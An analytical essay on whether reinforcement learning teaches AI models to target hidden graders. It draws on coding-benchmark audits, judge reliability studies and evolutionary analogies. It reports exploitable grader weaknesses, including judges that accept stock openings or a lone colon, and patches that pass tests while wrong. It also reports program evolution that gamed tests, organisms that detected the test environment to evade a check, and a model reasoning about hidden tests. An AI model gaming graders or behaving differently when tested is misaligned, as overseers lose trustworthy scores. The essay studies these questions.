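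Unit tests score the patch by running the patched program. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes with some tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and others that already passed and should still pass. The model isn't given any of these tests. The score is all or nothing, as in *SWE-Master*, so a patch that passes 49 out of 50 tests gets the same 0 as one that passes none.

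Django already had code that caught other malformed dates and returned a fallback text, so the natural repair is to make that code catch the new error too. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, examined patches from fifteen coding systems, and thirteen of them did this. All fifteen patches failed the test, which accepts only "0-0-0", the text that Django's own programmers had made the field return. That text does not appear in the fault report.

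A rubric judge arrives at its score without running anything. Gerek and colleagues first had one model explore the project as it stood before the fix and write a list of criteria, typically about ten. The criteria covered which files should change, whether the patch does what the report asks, whether it damages anything else and how the program should then behave. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. A second model read the report, the patch and the criteria, without the weights, and marked each criterion as met or unmet. If $s_i$ is 1 when criterion $i$ is met and $w_i$ is its weight, the score is

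$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A patch that meets two criteria of weight 3 and misses one of weight 2 scores 6/8, or 0.75. Of the thirteen patches that took the natural route, nine changed only the relevant file, and all nine scored 1.0.

A reward model uses neither tests nor a list. It reads the task and the attempt as text, and its network turns them into one number. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for coding agents, points out that a continuous score can separate patches that pass the same number of tests. In the usual method of training such a network, developers show it pairs of answers with a label for the better one. They adjust its weights until the difference between the two scores predicts the label:

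$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the model gives A an 82% chance of being the preferred one.

Gerek and colleagues did not run a reward model on the Django patches, so we can only guess how one would score them. The natural repair looks like many fixes that programmers approve, so a network trained on their preferences would probably score it highly. A network trained on which patches had passed Django's tests might have learned to favour "0-0-0". Someone who saw only the score could not tell which had happened.

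A patch can also pass the tests but score poorly on the rubric. Another report was a request to stop Django adding a default sort order to the grouping in certain database queries. One patch removed the whole mechanism, so sort orders that a programmer had explicitly requested no longer reached the grouping either. No designated test caught this, and the patch passed. The judge correctly marked the rubric's criterion about explicit orders as unmet, and the patch scored 0.083 on the rubric, against 0.958 for the official fix. However, Gerek and colleagues trace most of that gap to other criteria. Some of these required the official fix's mechanism, and on others the judge marked behaviour as missing when the patch had preserved it.

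A patch for a task from the astronomy package Astropy included a malformed line that stopped the program from loading. The rubric judge gave the patch a score of 0.943, but it failed the tests as soon as the program tried to start.

### How often graders are wrong

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes bad work and a false rejection when it fails good work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. The table gives some of the rates it reports.

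| Grader | Material | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares the final answer with a key | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model acting as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Test sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge applying a rubric | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% |
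| Weak judge applying a rubric | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Only the first two rows use the same problems, so the others do not support a ranking. The figures for rubric judges also treat the verdicts of a panel of stronger models as correct, and those verdicts may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2, whereas judging models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. The reward model in the table is an exception. Gupta and Joshi think the direction of a grader's errors depends less on its family than on what it checks and who built it.

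Error rates for unit tests are harder to establish, because there is no answer key for programs. Researchers usually write more tests and see what changes. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of a model's samples that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of such cases were wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, though ordinary attempts may seldom produce such a patch. When language models wrote tests to catch these patches, the new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the official fix.

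OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks by hand. In the first audit, of SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced a detail that the description had left open, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not mention. One problem, for example, is to make a code-diagramming program use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a working fix without a function of that name fails before any test runs. OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty problems, about 82 of them, are still 16% of its 500.

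The second audit covered SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated pipeline had flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers had flagged 249. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests can pass bad work because they cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the pipeline found it in 4.1%.

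Both audits examined tests that developers use to measure models, and the tests in a training run may be better or worse. But OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the fact that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to define what every correct change must do. Training tasks built from the history of public projects would have the same problem unless somebody rewrote the tests.

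### Whether a judge repeats itself

A test suite normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, except for a few tests whose results depend on the operating system or Python version. Models used as graders are less consistent because, like the policy, they sample their words at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it samples from its full set of probabilities.

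Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If 43 of 50 trials favour answer A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. The average was 13.6%, but few questions were near it. The median question had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these reversals may come from the order. Yagubyan also picked pairs of nearly equal quality, and the rates would probably be lower for ordinary pairs. But a policy's attempts at the same task may often be close in quality too, in which case these pairs resemble the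 ones a judge compares in training.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) had several judges evaluate the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for which experts have recorded their preferences, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much greater consistency with judges at temperature 0. For the sixteen judges they ran repeatedly, agreement between runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Temperature probably accounts for much of the difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Yagubyan found that using the lower temperature reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them.

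A steady judge may still be a poor one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best chance-corrected agreement with the human experts on MT-Bench. It matched them in 85% of the comparisons in which they had a preference, but its score on Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a chance level of one third, however, the correction would lower 0.85 only to about 0.77. The rest probably comes from the comparisons that the experts called ties, which the 85% leaves out.

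Rubric scores can vary between repeated judgements and between rubrics written for the same task, and Gerek and colleagues measured the two separately. When GPT-5.4 judged 400 patches five times each against fixed rubrics, 275 patches received the same score every time, and only 4.8% of the marks on single criteria varied between runs. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, and the spread between rubrics was four times the spread between repeated judgements. If a task keeps one rubric throughout training, the variation between rubrics doesn't make its scores inconsistent. It still makes them harder to predict for a model that can't see the rubric, because any of several reasonable rubrics could be in use.

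Features that have nothing to do with quality also affect judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of two answers changed the median judge's verdict in 9% of cases on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Position bias, measured as the distance between 50% and the win rate of the answer in one position, ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which favored one position about 69% of the time. When Yagubyan rephrased the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

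Length influences graders less than it used to. In all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues examined, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, though they used only one set of instructions and warn against generalising from it. Style still affects some graders. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that graders which don't run the code sometimes respond to stylistic patterns. Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test with a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning. After researchers trained a policy against the model, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

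### Random and repeatable error

An error rate does not show whether a model could learn to predict the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a grader by two probabilities. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$, so on average a wrong answer scores $\rho_0$ and a right one $1 - \rho_1$. They assume both probabilities are the same for every task and answer. Such errors are random, in that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders violate this assumption, since particular phrases can make a false acceptance more likely.

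Suppose two judges each pass 20% of the wrong answers in a sample (the numbers are invented). The first picks them at random. The second passes only those that begin with "Let me check this carefully", and passes all of them. An audit that only counts mistakes would rate the judges as equally good. But a policy could get every wrong answer past the second judge by opening with that phrase, while understanding the first judge wouldn't raise a wrong answer's chance of passing above 20%.

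Errors like the second judge's do occur. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers gave judging models single symbols or stock openings in place of real answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Some judges accepted a response that was only a colon. Larger judges did not reliably reject more of these responses than smaller ones.

A policy cannot use every repeatable error, though. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with an agreement between runs of 0.992, and had the strongest position bias. It makes the same mistake almost every time, but a policy could not gain from learning about the bias, because the training program decides which answer comes first. The "0-0-0" test's verdict never varies, and any model could write the required text, but nothing in the report indicates what that text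 is. If one attempt returned it by accident, the updates could reinforce it, but the policy would then have memorised the answer to only one task.

Replacing a grader can also change which errors a trained AI can exploit. In one experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) replaced running the tests with a model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. Using a different model for the predictions changed both the number and the pattern of errors, so a trick that works on one grader may fail on its replacement.

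The distinction matters for premise 3, that predicting verdicts raises the score. To predict an accurate grader's verdict, a model only needs to know whether the work is good, and a competent model can know that without any idea of a grader. Random error can't be predicted. Thinking about the grader can therefore raise the score only where the verdict departs from the quality of the work, or from the plain reading of the task, in a way the model can foresee. Random and repeatable errors also affect learning differently, and Gupta and Joshi find that the type of error matters more than its rate.

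### Predicting a grader that the model never sees

A model has several kinds of evidence about a hidden grader. Software projects usually contain older tests, which show what the programmers like to check and how they name things. The format of a task is also evidence. A mathematics problem that asks for the final answer in a box suggests a program that compares the boxed answer with a key, while a bug report attached to a code project suggests a test suite. The instructions may set a word limit, which a program can check, or list qualities that only a judge could assess.

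Public writing is the broadest source of information about graders. The text that language models learn from can include benchmark documentation, papers on training methods and software release notes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, describes which graders one developer used at which stage. A later model trained on such accounts could begin its own reinforcement learning with information about how developers commonly score attempts.

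OpenAI gives an example that combines two of these sources. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1, a detail found in the release notes. It decided to implement the parameter and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had inferred that there was a hidden grader and also remembered what it would check. The inference would apply to other tasks in the same format, but the memory helps with only this one. This was an evaluation, and a single line of reasoning can't establish why the model acted as it did. However, Højmark and colleagues note that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without any special prompting.

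The work of Gerek and colleagues, though designed for another purpose, also gives a rough estimate of how predictable hidden tests are. Their two models had access to the fault report, the project and the patch, all of which a policy also has, but not to the tests. When one patch passed and another failed on the same task, the rubric score was higher for the passing patch 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score ranked every passing patch above every failing one in 27% of the tasks and did no better than chance in 9%.

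Several features of the study could have inflated the 83%. Gerek and colleagues improved the instructions for writing rubrics with an automated search that used pass and fail results from 85 of the tasks. This seems to have mattered little, because the figure for the remaining tasks was 84%. The model that wrote the rubrics also had access to the length of the official fix, and both models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in earlier training. But a policy that had been trained on thousands of similar tasks might predict better than two models that had not.

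With these measurements, the three kinds of grader can be rated on the properties that the argument needs.

| Grader | Explicit | Consistent | Predictable to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Fully. Anyone with the files can read which results they require. | High on the same code. Between tasks, strictness varies with whoever wrote the tests. | Mostly, from the task and ordinary programming knowledge. Very poor where a test requires an unstated name or value. |
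| Reward model | As a device only. The standard is spread over the network's weights. | High on the same text, but two wordings of the same content can score differently. | In part, through general regularities such as a preferred style. |
| Rubric judge | The criteria are readable, but the way the judge applies them is not. | Moderate to high with a fixed rubric and low temperature, and lower otherwise. | Well for the main requirements, and poorly for the exact list and weights. |

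Premise 1 therefore holds for all three. Premise 2 holds for many verdicts but fails for some, including some that the grader gets wrong.

### Many graders and one criterion

Real training runs mix graders, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, and developers revise them, as in *LEGO-RL*. Norman and colleagues add that judges that companies host online can change without notice. A sceptic can therefore argue that "the grader's score" only names whatever produced the number on each occasion, just as "fitness" names whatever helped the finches of Daphne Major in a given year. For example, a model may score better with short answers under a word limit and with long ones elsewhere.

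No behaviour scores best under every grader. Graders also make different errors, since answer rules tend to reject correct answers and judging models tend to accept wrong ones. Even an unchanged grader can become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

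They also report that nine leading judging models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdict contained only about as much independent information as two votes. This weakens the objection because, at least among judges, the number of graders overstates how much they differ. Whether a model can predict its graders is a separate question from how a mixture of graders changes what training favours.

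More importantly, some features of grading stay the same even when developers mix and revise graders. An episode ends in a score, usually within seconds or minutes, and the score comes from a known kind of process. The model can infer from the task which kind of grader is likely, and then what that kind tends to pass. Either inference may be wrong, but the model has some basis for both. The grader also normally exists before the attempt begins. Developers revise graders between tasks or training runs, but seldom during an attempt.

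"Whatever this task's grader will pass" is an abstraction, like fitness, but each attempt has a definite result, or at least a definite probability of passing if the grader is noisy. Anyone with access to the grader can find this out by running it. A finch has no comparable starting point, because the value of its beak depends on weather and competitors that have not yet arrived.

Knowing only that some process will score the work is still of little use to a model. None of the fifteen systems could have worked out from that alone that it should return "0-0-0". A model also needs to know about particular graders, and without that knowledge its best option is to repair the fault as the report describes it.

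## Organisms selected by a fixed test

Breeders and experimenters select plants, animals and programs using a test that they fix in advance and apply for generations. Their results bear on the two explanations of why organisms do not want fitness. The first is that organisms lack this goal only because fitness is obscure, in which case breeding might produce organisms that want to pass the breeder's test. The second is that selection on genomes cannot produce such a goal, in which case breeding should produce only traits that help organisms pass.

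### Maize selected by chemical analysis

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began to breed maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. He founded four strains from one ordinary variety, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. The breeders used an explicit and very steady criterion. In each generation they analysed individual ears chemically and, for most of the experiment, kept about one in five for seed (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

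Breeders summarise the response to such selection in one equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed their strain's average, $R$ is the improvement in the next generation, and $h^2$ is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. In the first nine generations of the high-oil strain, $h^2$ was 0.50 and oil rose by 0.22 percentage points per generation. The chosen ears must therefore have had about 0.44 points more oil than average.

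*Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reported that these small steps had raised oil from 4.70% to 7.37% in ten generations. After a hundred generations, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the high-oil and low-oil strains had 20% and 1% oil, and the high-protein and low-protein strains had 32% and 4% protein. By generation 61 the strains' averages were already outside the range of any unselected maize. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, none by more than 2%.

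Other properties of the kernel changed too. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil strain, starch fell from 43.5% of the kernel to 33.6%. Protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both oil strains over the first 70 generations, although nobody was selecting for it. Progress in the low-oil strain eventually stopped, which *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes to the limits of measurement. A breeder who cannot measure a difference between two ears has no reason to prefer either, just as a group of attempts with identical scores produces no update to an AI model.

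After 48 generations, the breeders reversed the direction of selection in a branch of each strain. Three of the four branches seemed to respond within two generations. The fourth, now selected for more oil after decades of selection for less, responded later.

Maize has no brain, so it could not have wanted to be selected. The experiment shows how closely selection by a consistent test can fit an organism to that test without the organism trying to pass it.

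### Hens selected by the cage

Hens have brains, and they learn. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982. Hens in shared cages often peck one another, sometimes fatally. Muir housed the offspring of each cockerel together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. An unselected line lived in single cages for comparison.

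In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among the unselected hens living alone. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. The average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169 and laid on 68% of her days instead of 52%. At the old laying rate, 348 days would have yielded about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for most of the gain.

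Selecting hens for their own output can harm their neighbours. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop also peck and cannibalise the others, so a farmer who breeds from them may end up with fewer eggs overall. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than twenty years of selection raised egg production in a commercial line, Dekalb XL, but deaths from aggression and related pecking rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. Muir's experiment had no individually selected line, so these results come from different flocks. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites similar results in flour beetles and the small plant *Arabidopsis*, where selecting groups changed a trait and selecting individuals did not.

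A hen that gains by injuring her neighbours resembles a model that games its tests, since her own egg count rises while the flock's output may fall. Neither she nor Muir's gentler hens needed to know that anyone was counting. Nobody looked for a wish to be chosen in these birds, but it is hard to see how the procedure could have favoured one. Muir kept explicit records and applied a steady standard, but a hen had no cue that connected her behaviour with the fate of her family line.

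The evidence from the hens therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The hens had no wish to pass the test, as the genome explanation predicts, but this could also be because the test was hidden from them, as fitness is hidden from a deer.

### Weeds that look like rice

A human inspector can also select organisms without intending to breed anything. Rice farmers in Asia traditionally weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Barnyard grass usually sprawls along the ground and often has red stems, but Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* explains that the form that grows among rice has green stems and stands upright. Genomic evidence suggests that this form emerged in the Yangtze basin about 1,000 years ago, when the population was growing quickly and farmers may have been weeding more intensively.

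The researchers established the difference in form by growing the weeds under the same conditions. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* reports that they planted more than 800 Chinese samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the trial the next year with about 250 samples.

Hand weeding acted only on what a farmer could see. It changed the weed's stem colour and angle of growth, but the plant remained one of the world's worst agricultural weeds. A judging model that reads a patch without running it is similarly limited, because a fault that is not visible in the text cannot lower the score.

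The mimic never became widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, suspects this is because farming there relies on machines, which do not select weeds by how much they look like rice. The team has also asked whether herbicides are now undoing the mimicry in Asia, and whether looking like rice puts the plant at a disadvantage. If either is true, mimicry should decline where hand weeding stops, but only over generations, because a single plant cannot turn its stems red in response to a change in how farmers control weeds.

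### Programs that evolved against a test

Programs can evolve too, and the criterion that selects them is sometimes the same as in AI training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and letting the candidates that pass more tests leave more offspring.

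In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another trial, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. Mutation produced a candidate that deleted the files when it ran, and the flawed test function happened to reward this by giving a perfect score to that candidate and all its competitors. A candidate that understood the test would be unlikely to choose to raise its competitors' scores too.

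Charles Ofria's experiment is more revealing, because his digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, behaved differently when he tested them. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so made more copies. Ofria wanted to study how populations evolve to withstand frequent mutations, so he had to stop their copying rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

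Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. This let them pass a test that removed fast copiers and still copy quickly once they were back in the normal environment.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that no input marked the test any longer. This improved matters, but copying rates continued to rise, because organisms had started to perform the useful tasks at random. In a simplified version, suppose an organism performs a task with probability $p$ and the test gives it one opportunity. Its chance of passing is then

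$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - p$$

and afterwards it gets the benefit of the task on a fraction $p$ of occasions. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, half of such mutants pass, and the survivors copy faster than their parents did. An organism that could recognise the test would have passed every time and performed the task on every other occasion. Matching the inputs therefore made evasion more expensive without making it unprofitable.

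Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors, rather than relying on the separate test.

The first group of organisms comes closer to targeting than the maize or the hens, because a cue present when they acted changed what they did. But they inherited the link between cue and response, which selection had produced, and no individual organism worked it out. Reward-seeking requires beliefs about what the test rewards, and the organisms had none. If Ofria had started deleting slow copiers instead, they would have kept halting in the test and died.

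### What representing the test adds

Selection by a consistent test can thus fit organisms' behaviour closely to the test even if they have no representation of it. If the test also leaves a cue that the organisms can recognise, selection can produce behaviour that depends on the cue, but neither kind of behaviour amounts to wanting to pass the test.

Receiving the score also does not make a learner aim at it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which evolving neural networks received a reward or a punishment each time they ate something. The experimenters changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that the networks would have to learn this during their lives. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its most recent reward. This strategy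 stopped working when the experimenters randomised the order.

Being able to represent the test helps a learner most when the test changes. The maize breeders needed further generations of selection to reverse a change in a strain, but a student who hears that the examiner now wants short answers can write shorter ones the same afternoon. She can also prepare for an examiner she has never met by asking what examiners of that kind usually want. Selection, by contrast, can fit a response only to tests that an organism's ancestors faced.

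Representing the test also takes effort, and a learner that wrongly believes it is being tested will behave badly in the ordinary case. If the test never changes, a fixed habit can do as well without these drawbacks. A constant test may therefore give a learner less reason to think about the test than one that varies in ways the learner can foresee, even though constancy makes it easier to learn what the test favours.

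An experiment to distinguish between the two explanations would need clever animals and a test they could understand. A breeder might give each animal many different puzzles, let it see what the judge rewarded, and breed from the highest scorers. If their descendants began to study the judge when given a new puzzle, selection on genomes would have favoured targeting. The breeding programmes described here gave the organisms no such opportunity.

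### Whether the concept of fitness was missing

Another reason people don't want inclusive fitness, Pope argues, is that no ancestral brain contained the concept. Selection can strengthen a motive only if some individuals have it, act on it, leave more descendants as a result and pass the disposition on. A desire for inclusive fitness fails the first condition. Darwin published his account of natural selection in 1859, and Hamilton formulated inclusive fitness in 1964.

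The argument is sound for that exact concept, but it also limits what we can learn from modern people. So8res's thought experiments show that understanding the concept does not create the desire, but not what selection would have done over thousands of years with people who had both. Only about six generations have passed since Darwin's book. Muir's hens changed in fewer, but Muir discarded whole families at each step, and the hens already had heritable differences in pecking.

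Grandchildren provide a better test of whether the main obstacle was that our ancestors lacked a concept of fitness, because they knew what grandchildren were and could count them. The number of surviving grandchildren is also a much better guide to fitness than the sweetness of a fruit. If the missing concept had been the main obstacle, selection could have made the desire for as many grandchildren as possible the ruling human motive. Many people do want grandchildren, and selection may well be part of the reason. But people spend far more of an ordinary day pursuing comfort, status, friendship and curiosity, and few who have two grandchildren feel a pressing need for a hundred. These are everyday observations, not measurements, but they suggest that something besides a missing concept kept the motive weak.

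Delay may be one reason evolved organisms could not target what selects them. Grandchildren arrive decades after the decisions that lead to them, so even a person who wanted grandchildren above all would learn little from experience about what to do today. Limited reasoning may be another reason. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, desires for particular acts are useful because reasoning is limited.

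The genome also has no simple way to refer to a learned concept. Each child learns from experience what a grandchild is, and genes cannot specify in advance which connections in the brain will hold the idea. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals of most species do not pass on what they learn. Even if a hen had somehow worked out Muir's test, her chicks would have had to work it out for themselves.

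A language model may already have the concept of a grader, and whatever one training update strengthens carries over to the next attempt. But the grandchildren example is a reason not to assume that a model will be motivated by a concept just because it has it. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* describes the common worry that training with a scoring rule and a set of examples can reliably produce the right outputs without controlling which internal mechanism produces them.

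## When reinforcement learning favours targeting the grader

Premises 3 and 4 are meant to explain how a model's knowledge of its grader becomes a motive: predicting the verdict raises the score on many tasks, and training strengthens whatever raises the score across tasks. Alex Turner objected to this kind of reasoning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that selecting agents for high reward is not sufficient reason to expect them to want reward.

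### What a reward does

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward changes the learner's weights. He imagines a person who trains an AI agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the agent's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and put it away. Later the agent becomes capable enough to learn that the button causes the updates. It could now press the button itself, but that would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and nothing in its training has given it that goal.

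An agent might start out thinking "if I put this away, I will get a reward", and reinforcement might strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the agent could just as well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". The wall is blue at every success too, but nobody expects the agent to end up wanting blue walls.

A common argument for expecting reward-seeking is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at high reward. Turner answers that, by the same argument, evolution should have produced organisms that aim at genetic fitness. This refutes the general claim that selecting for something produces a desire for it. But organisms could not predict their fitness, so the comparison does not settle what happens when a learner can predict the criterion that selects it.

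His other answer also applies to predictable criteria. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. An agent that wants any of the three does equally well.

The objection is strongest in an extreme case, which *Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts. A model could memorise a table of good actions for every training task. The table would score perfectly without containing any representation of reward.

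Turner denies something narrower than reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. His "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A model that hopes to be deployed, and so works out what the hidden tests check, need not have that preference, but its beliefs about the grader still guide its actions. Training could therefore favour targeting the grader even if Turner is right that reward will not be a trained model's main goal.

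### When the reasoning is already there

Turner himself described a way in which reward could become a goal. When someone eats pizza with friends while thinking about the friends and the food, the pleasure strengthens those thoughts. But if the person is thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the pleasure strengthens the habit of doing things because they are rewarding. Turner considered this possible but expected an agent to acquire other drives first. He also noted that he had not analysed what changes when the learner is a language model already trained on a great deal of text.

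He has since accepted that such a model understands the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he is now less sceptical that training could strengthen reasoning about reward. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer on its own.

An update changes the probability of a whole attempt, including any reasoning the model wrote before it acted. If remarks about hidden tests are more common in passing attempts than in failing ones, training will make such remarks more likely, even if the model doesn't have reward as a goal.

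The memorised table also has a practical weakness, because it has no entry for an unfamiliar task. A model might instead work out what would pass.

Writers also disagree about which learning algorithms the objection covers. Turner restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely without first learning to predict their consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, contrasts this with the writer gwern's claim that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's claim is easy to accept for an agent that plans by calculating which actions a reward function would score highest.

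The training loop described for language models is a policy-gradient method, so Turner's essay applies to it. However, a model trained this way can make plans in its written reasoning, and the algorithm does not determine what those plans aim at. That depends on how often the model initially reasons about reward, how much that reasoning helps, and how quickly the model improves without it.

### A model with two routes to a good score

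*Physics of RL* represents these three quantities in a simple mathematical model. Every attempt at a task either reasons about reward or does not, and the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_l$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $s_r$ is its success rate when it does, and $s_l$ is its success rate when it does not. The post calls $s_l$ the local skill. It calls the difference $s_r - s_l$ the skill gap, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that this gap is positive on many tasks.

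Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of one adjustable parameter:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A sigmoid converts any number into a probability $\sigma$. Its slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so it is steepest when the probability is one half and almost flat when it is near 0 or 1. Training increases $R$ by changing each parameter in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which $R$ rises with that parameter. The gradients below are reconstructed from the post's verbal definitions, and the post's own notation may differ.

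Let $z$ be the parameter behind $p$, $x$ the one behind $s_r$ and $y$ the one behind $s_l$. When $p$ rises by a small amount, $R$ rises by that amount times $s_r - s_l$. Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid gives the pull on the habit of reasoning about reward:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s_r - s_l)$$

The same steps give the pulls on the two skills:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,s_l(1-s_l) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = p\,s_r(1-s_r)$$

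The factors $p$ and $1-p$ mean that the model gets better at whichever kind of attempt it makes more often. The post also gives each skill its own learning rate, which it calls learnability. All the rates are 1 here.

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the pull on the habit is small when the habit is rare. If $p$ is 0.01, only about 15% of groups of sixteen attempts will contain at least one that reasons about reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar difficulty. Models had to decide when to switch from an action that usually worked to an alternative. Where the models had rarely switched before reinforcement learning, training kept rewarding the usual action and cut their already small probability of choosing the alternative by between a quarter and a half.

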